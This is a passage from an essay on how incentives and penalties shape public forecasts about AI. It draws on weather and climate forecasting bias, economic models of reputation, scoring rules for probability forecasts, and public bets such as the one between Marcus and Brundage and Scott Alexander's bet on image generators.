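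Players with cheap protection paid for it by default, so reassuring forecasts lost credibility with them. Among players with expensive protection, warnings lost credibility instead, and the effect was somewhat larger. If audiences for AI forecasts behave the same way, a few errors will most hurt whoever is asking listeners to change their minds. A failed forecast would then hurt warners more among people who assume AI is harmless, and skeptics more among people who already fear it.

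The game's results apply better to advice than to argument, because the players had no reason to like or dislike the source. The two kinds of error were also mixed together, so the results don't show which kind the players penalized more.

### Rain forecasts and climate projections

Television weather forecasting is the standard example of a bias toward alarm. J. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim (2008) checked 14 months of rain forecasts for 42 places from the Weather Channel, an American cable network. Forecasts for the next few days were fairly reliable overall, but the channel overstated small chances of rain. When it forecast a 20% chance, rain fell only about 5% of the time.

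The statistician Nate Silver, who made the finding famous in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), attributed it to unequal penalties, since viewers curse the forecaster when rain spoils a picnic but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. An executive at the channel told him that an unbiased forecast would probably get them into trouble.

This explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from others. The channel may have thought viewers would ignore a 5% chance, or it may have rounded small numbers up out of habit. The bias does limited harm if it is stable, because regular viewers can learn that 20% means "probably dry".

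Climate scientists may instead lean toward understatement. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) argued that these scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", pointing to effects of warming that official assessments had underestimated and to fewer cases of overestimation. They attributed the pattern mainly to scientific norms such as restraint and moderation. A scientist who breaks these norms risks a charge of "alarmism" from critics and a loss of respect from colleagues, so the norms work much like a heavy penalty for false alarms.

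One objection is that the conclusion depends on which projections we check. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 older projections of global temperature with what happened. Ten matched the observed warming, and 14 did after the researchers adjusted for differences between expected and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. This makes a general bias in the temperature projections unlikely, though it doesn't rule one out for ice or sea level. Official assessments have also overstated the danger. In 2007 the UN's climate panel reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim it later withdrew.

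Ignorance may also explain low estimates. In 2007, the panel's main estimates of sea-level rise did not include any future acceleration in the flow of ice into the sea, because scientists could not yet calculate it. An estimate that omits a known danger will probably be too low, even if the scientists who made it were not afraid of anyone.

More generally, biased forecasts don't necessarily imply unequal penalties. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) shows that forecasts can be biased even when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally. This can happen if the forecast influences policy, the policy changes the outcome, and the forecaster doesn't know how policymakers will react.

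Suppose 100 accidents will happen if nobody acts, and officials are equally likely to ignore the forecast or to prevent as many accidents as it predicts. A forecaster who wants the smallest average squared error should predict 60. Either 100 or 40 accidents will then happen, an average of 70, so the best forecast is ten too low. A prediction of about 67 would be right on average, but it would make the outcome less predictable and increase the expected squared error from 1,000 to about 1,111.

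Forecasts about AI can influence policy too, so a bias in them would not prove that audiences penalize the two errors unequally. Comparing people who do the same job under different incentives, as Hong and Kubik did with stock analysts, is more convincing. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison for AI forecasters.

### When followers forgive both errors

Forecasters are free to say what they think when their audience forgives false alarms and false reassurance equally, but only if they gain nothing else by taking a side.

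Suppose a warning also brings attention worth *A*, whatever happens later. The threshold for warning falls to (*F* − *A*)/(*F* + *M*). For a skeptic whose readers reward reassurance instead, it rises to (*F* + *A*)/(*F* + *M*). If attention is worth 2, the results are:

| Penalty for each error | Warner's threshold | Skeptic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% |

Attention makes only a modest difference when the audience penalizes errors heavily. If the penalties are light, the warner gains by warning of anything possible and the skeptic gains by reassuring people about anything short of certain, even though the penalties for false alarms and false reassurance are equal in both cases. Whether audiences penalize the two errors equally therefore matters less if both penalties are small compared with the rewards for speaking up.

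Certainty seems to attract attention, as does taking a side. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who says the surest way to build a popular following is to take strong positions that leave no room for doubt. Commentators who say the market could go either way get few podcast invitations. Zalewski also describes a feedback loop in which provocative opinions attract more approval and the writer's opinions harden, eventually becoming a personal brand that the writer can't easily change. People with more nuanced views get no reaction, or scorn from both sides. His example is Zitron, but someone who warns that everyone will die has the same advantage over someone who puts the chance at "more than 10%".

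Luu agrees about the incentives but offers a counterexample. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about using AI, writes in a style Luu calls the opposite of clickbait. Luu suspects that Willison's blog has been the most widely read among programmers for the past three or four years, and that Willison has a larger audience than Zitron among programmers and other serious users of AI. Sponsors pay Willison enough to work full time on free software.

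Willison's example shows that a careful writer can make a living, but not that careful writers do as well as those who sound certain. Luu is guessing at the size of both audiences, and he concedes that Zitron reaches people Willison never could. Willison also writes mostly about what current tools can do, so he has fewer forecasts to get wrong. Luu recommends whitequark as a careful critic of AI, but whitequark has a much smaller following than Zitron.

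Willison's and Zitron's audiences probably differ in how easily they can catch a mistake. Willison's readers can try a tool the same afternoon and find out whether he described it correctly. In one interview, Zitron answered a claim of recent progress with "have they?" When Luu looked at the top comments under the video, they all supported Zitron, and some accused the interviewer of bias. An audience like that imposes almost no penalty, and arguing with the interviewer may even have helped him.

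Some forecasters may stick to an opinion because changing it would look bad. Lukyanov (2026), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, models experts who give a forecast, receive new evidence and then give a final forecast. Their pay depends on how able they seem. The less able ones sometimes repeat their first forecast even though the evidence contradicts it, and they are more likely to do this after hearing that a colleague agreed with them.

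In the model, the colleague's agreement is independent evidence, so being swayed by it is partly reasonable. Warners and skeptics also hear a lot of agreement from their own side, but much of it repeats arguments they have already heard. This agreement should sway them less than a colleague's agreement sways the experts in the model, though it may feel just as convincing.

### The retreat from dates

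A forecaster can also avoid penalties by making it impossible to tell when a forecast has failed. In one post that Luu checked, Zitron wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", though he stood by his prediction. Luu found that Zitron then made fewer dated claims and more open-ended ones, and wonders whether the earlier misses were the reason.

Instead of giving dates, Zitron proposed spelling out what would count as the AI bubble bursting. That would improve on a date with no test. But an undated warning still carries no penalty for a false alarm, so the threshold for issuing one falls to zero.

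A vague test protects a skeptic who says "never", but leaving out the date doesn't. For example, the claim that models lack "real understanding" is hard to refute with or without a deadline. Leaving out the date helps warners more than skeptics, who gain more from a vague test, although Zitron's financial warnings show that one person can use both.

Some warners also played down the importance of dates after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, but Kokotajlo's group kept publishing revised ones.

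A cautious expert might avoid making predictions. Smirnov and Starkov (2026), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, study an analyst who cares about his reputation and chooses when to make a prediction. In their model, any prediction lowers his reputation at first, and a late one lowers it more. An analyst who says nothing gradually comes to seem more competent. If real audiences judge experts this way, experts with the most reputation to lose will tend to stay quiet, and more public forecasts will come from people who care more about attention than about seeming competent.

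### Probabilities and outside graders

Stating the probability of an event by a set date would let people report a belief of 40% as 40% instead of turning it into a warning or a reassurance. Scoring those forecasts would also penalize exaggeration. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecaster who believes 40% can expect a score of 0.24 by announcing 40%, 0.49 by announcing 90%, and 0.33 by announcing 10%.

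This works best for people who make many forecasts that resolve quickly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 20 events whose true chance is 5%. On average, one of them will happen. If 20% were right, the chance of seeing one event or none would be only about 7%, so the exaggeration would already be noticeable. A weather channel can make that many forecasts in a day, but few people have made 20 comparable forecasts about AI disasters. The cost-loss game also showed that giving probabilities does not fully protect a forecaster from the cry-wolf effect.

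Grading by outsiders could help audiences, and a forecaster who accepts strict grading may also gain influence, as long as the audience knows that bad grades would hurt the forecaster. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) models a company that gives a customer probability forecasts and is penalized when they depart from the truth. When the penalty is small, the forecasts are less accurate and the customer responds to them less. When it is large enough, the company does as well as if it could commit in advance to a forecasting policy.

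But audiences often ignore accuracy grades. In 2022 Luu published a grade for Kurzweil's predictions far below the 86% accuracy Kurzweil claims, yet Luu reports that people still treat the 86% figure as an established fact. Grades would have more effect if they reached editors, funders and officials who had agreed in advance to use them.

Graders also have to choose a score, and some scores penalize errors in one direction more than the other. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) examines scores for forecasts that spread probability over a range of numbers, such as next week's deaths from Covid-19. All of these scores reward forecasters who know the true probabilities and report them, but they differ in how they treat forecasters who get the probabilities wrong.

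For bell-shaped forecasts, the logarithmic score favors an underconfident forecaster whose range is twice the correct width over an overconfident one whose range is half the correct width. The continuous ranked probability score, another common measure, favors the overconfident one. The choice of score also changed the ranking of the leading Covid-19 forecasting teams. Someone grading forecasts of the year AGI will arrive would also have to choose a score, and should do so before seeing the forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, the Brier and logarithmic scores treat the two errors alike.

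Graders should probably collect forecasts before the forecasters hear from one another. In Lukyanov's model, the rule that produces the most correct decisions is to hide every disagreement, and some agreements, until both experts have given their final forecasts. In his illustrative case, this rule produced only about three more correct decisions per thousand than telling the experts everything. When missing an event was nine times as bad as a false alarm, revealing nothing was better than using that rule.

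### Public bets

In a bet, the two sides agree on the penalties beforehand. Someone who loses *F* if the event doesn't happen and wins *M* if it does should accept only if they think its probability is above *F*/(*F* + *M*), the same formula as the reporting threshold. A bet therefore reveals something about what each side believes. If the warner and the skeptic who both believe 40% tried to arrange a bet, they would find out that they agreed, because they could find no odds that appealed to both. Any bet that was good for one at 40% would be equally bad for the other.

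The odds of a bet can show that one side is confident while showing little about the other side's confidence. In December 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if he does. Judged only by the money, the bet made sense for Brundage if he thought AI was at least 91% likely to succeed, and for Marcus if he thought it was at least 9% likely to fail.

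Scott Alexander's bet on image generators shows how much a good test can settle. In June 2022, the models often muddled descriptions with several parts, and Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that this would change by June 2025. They agreed on five prompts, such as a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, any of ten images was right in every detail. They also named a judge in case they disagreed.

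Even so, they had trouble deciding who had won. Three months later Alexander announced that he had, using pictures from a Google model. The model would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and readers objected that some of the pictures didn't match the prompts even allowing for that change. He withdrew the claim. In 2025 he again announced that he had won, using a newer OpenAI model that followed the prompts far better.

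The episode supports betting as a remedy, because the written terms let readers catch a premature claim and the deadline gave both men a reason to return to the question. But the bet settled only whether its terms were met. Someone who thinks models still don't understand how the parts of a sentence fit together can accept the result and offer a harder prompt, as Marcus does with language models.

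A stake of $100 is also tiny compared with what a large audience is worth. In the example where attention is worth 2, a bet would have to raise the penalties well above 2 to have much effect on what people said. Alexander had promised to announce the result on his blog whether he won or lost, and for a writer with many readers, that promise was probably the larger stake.

Someone who bets on extinction has to be paid in advance, because they couldn't collect if they won. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity has survived until January 1, 2030. This is equivalent to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Many people who expect to see 2030 borrow at higher rates, so Yudkowsky's acceptance reveals very little about how likely he thinks extinction is.
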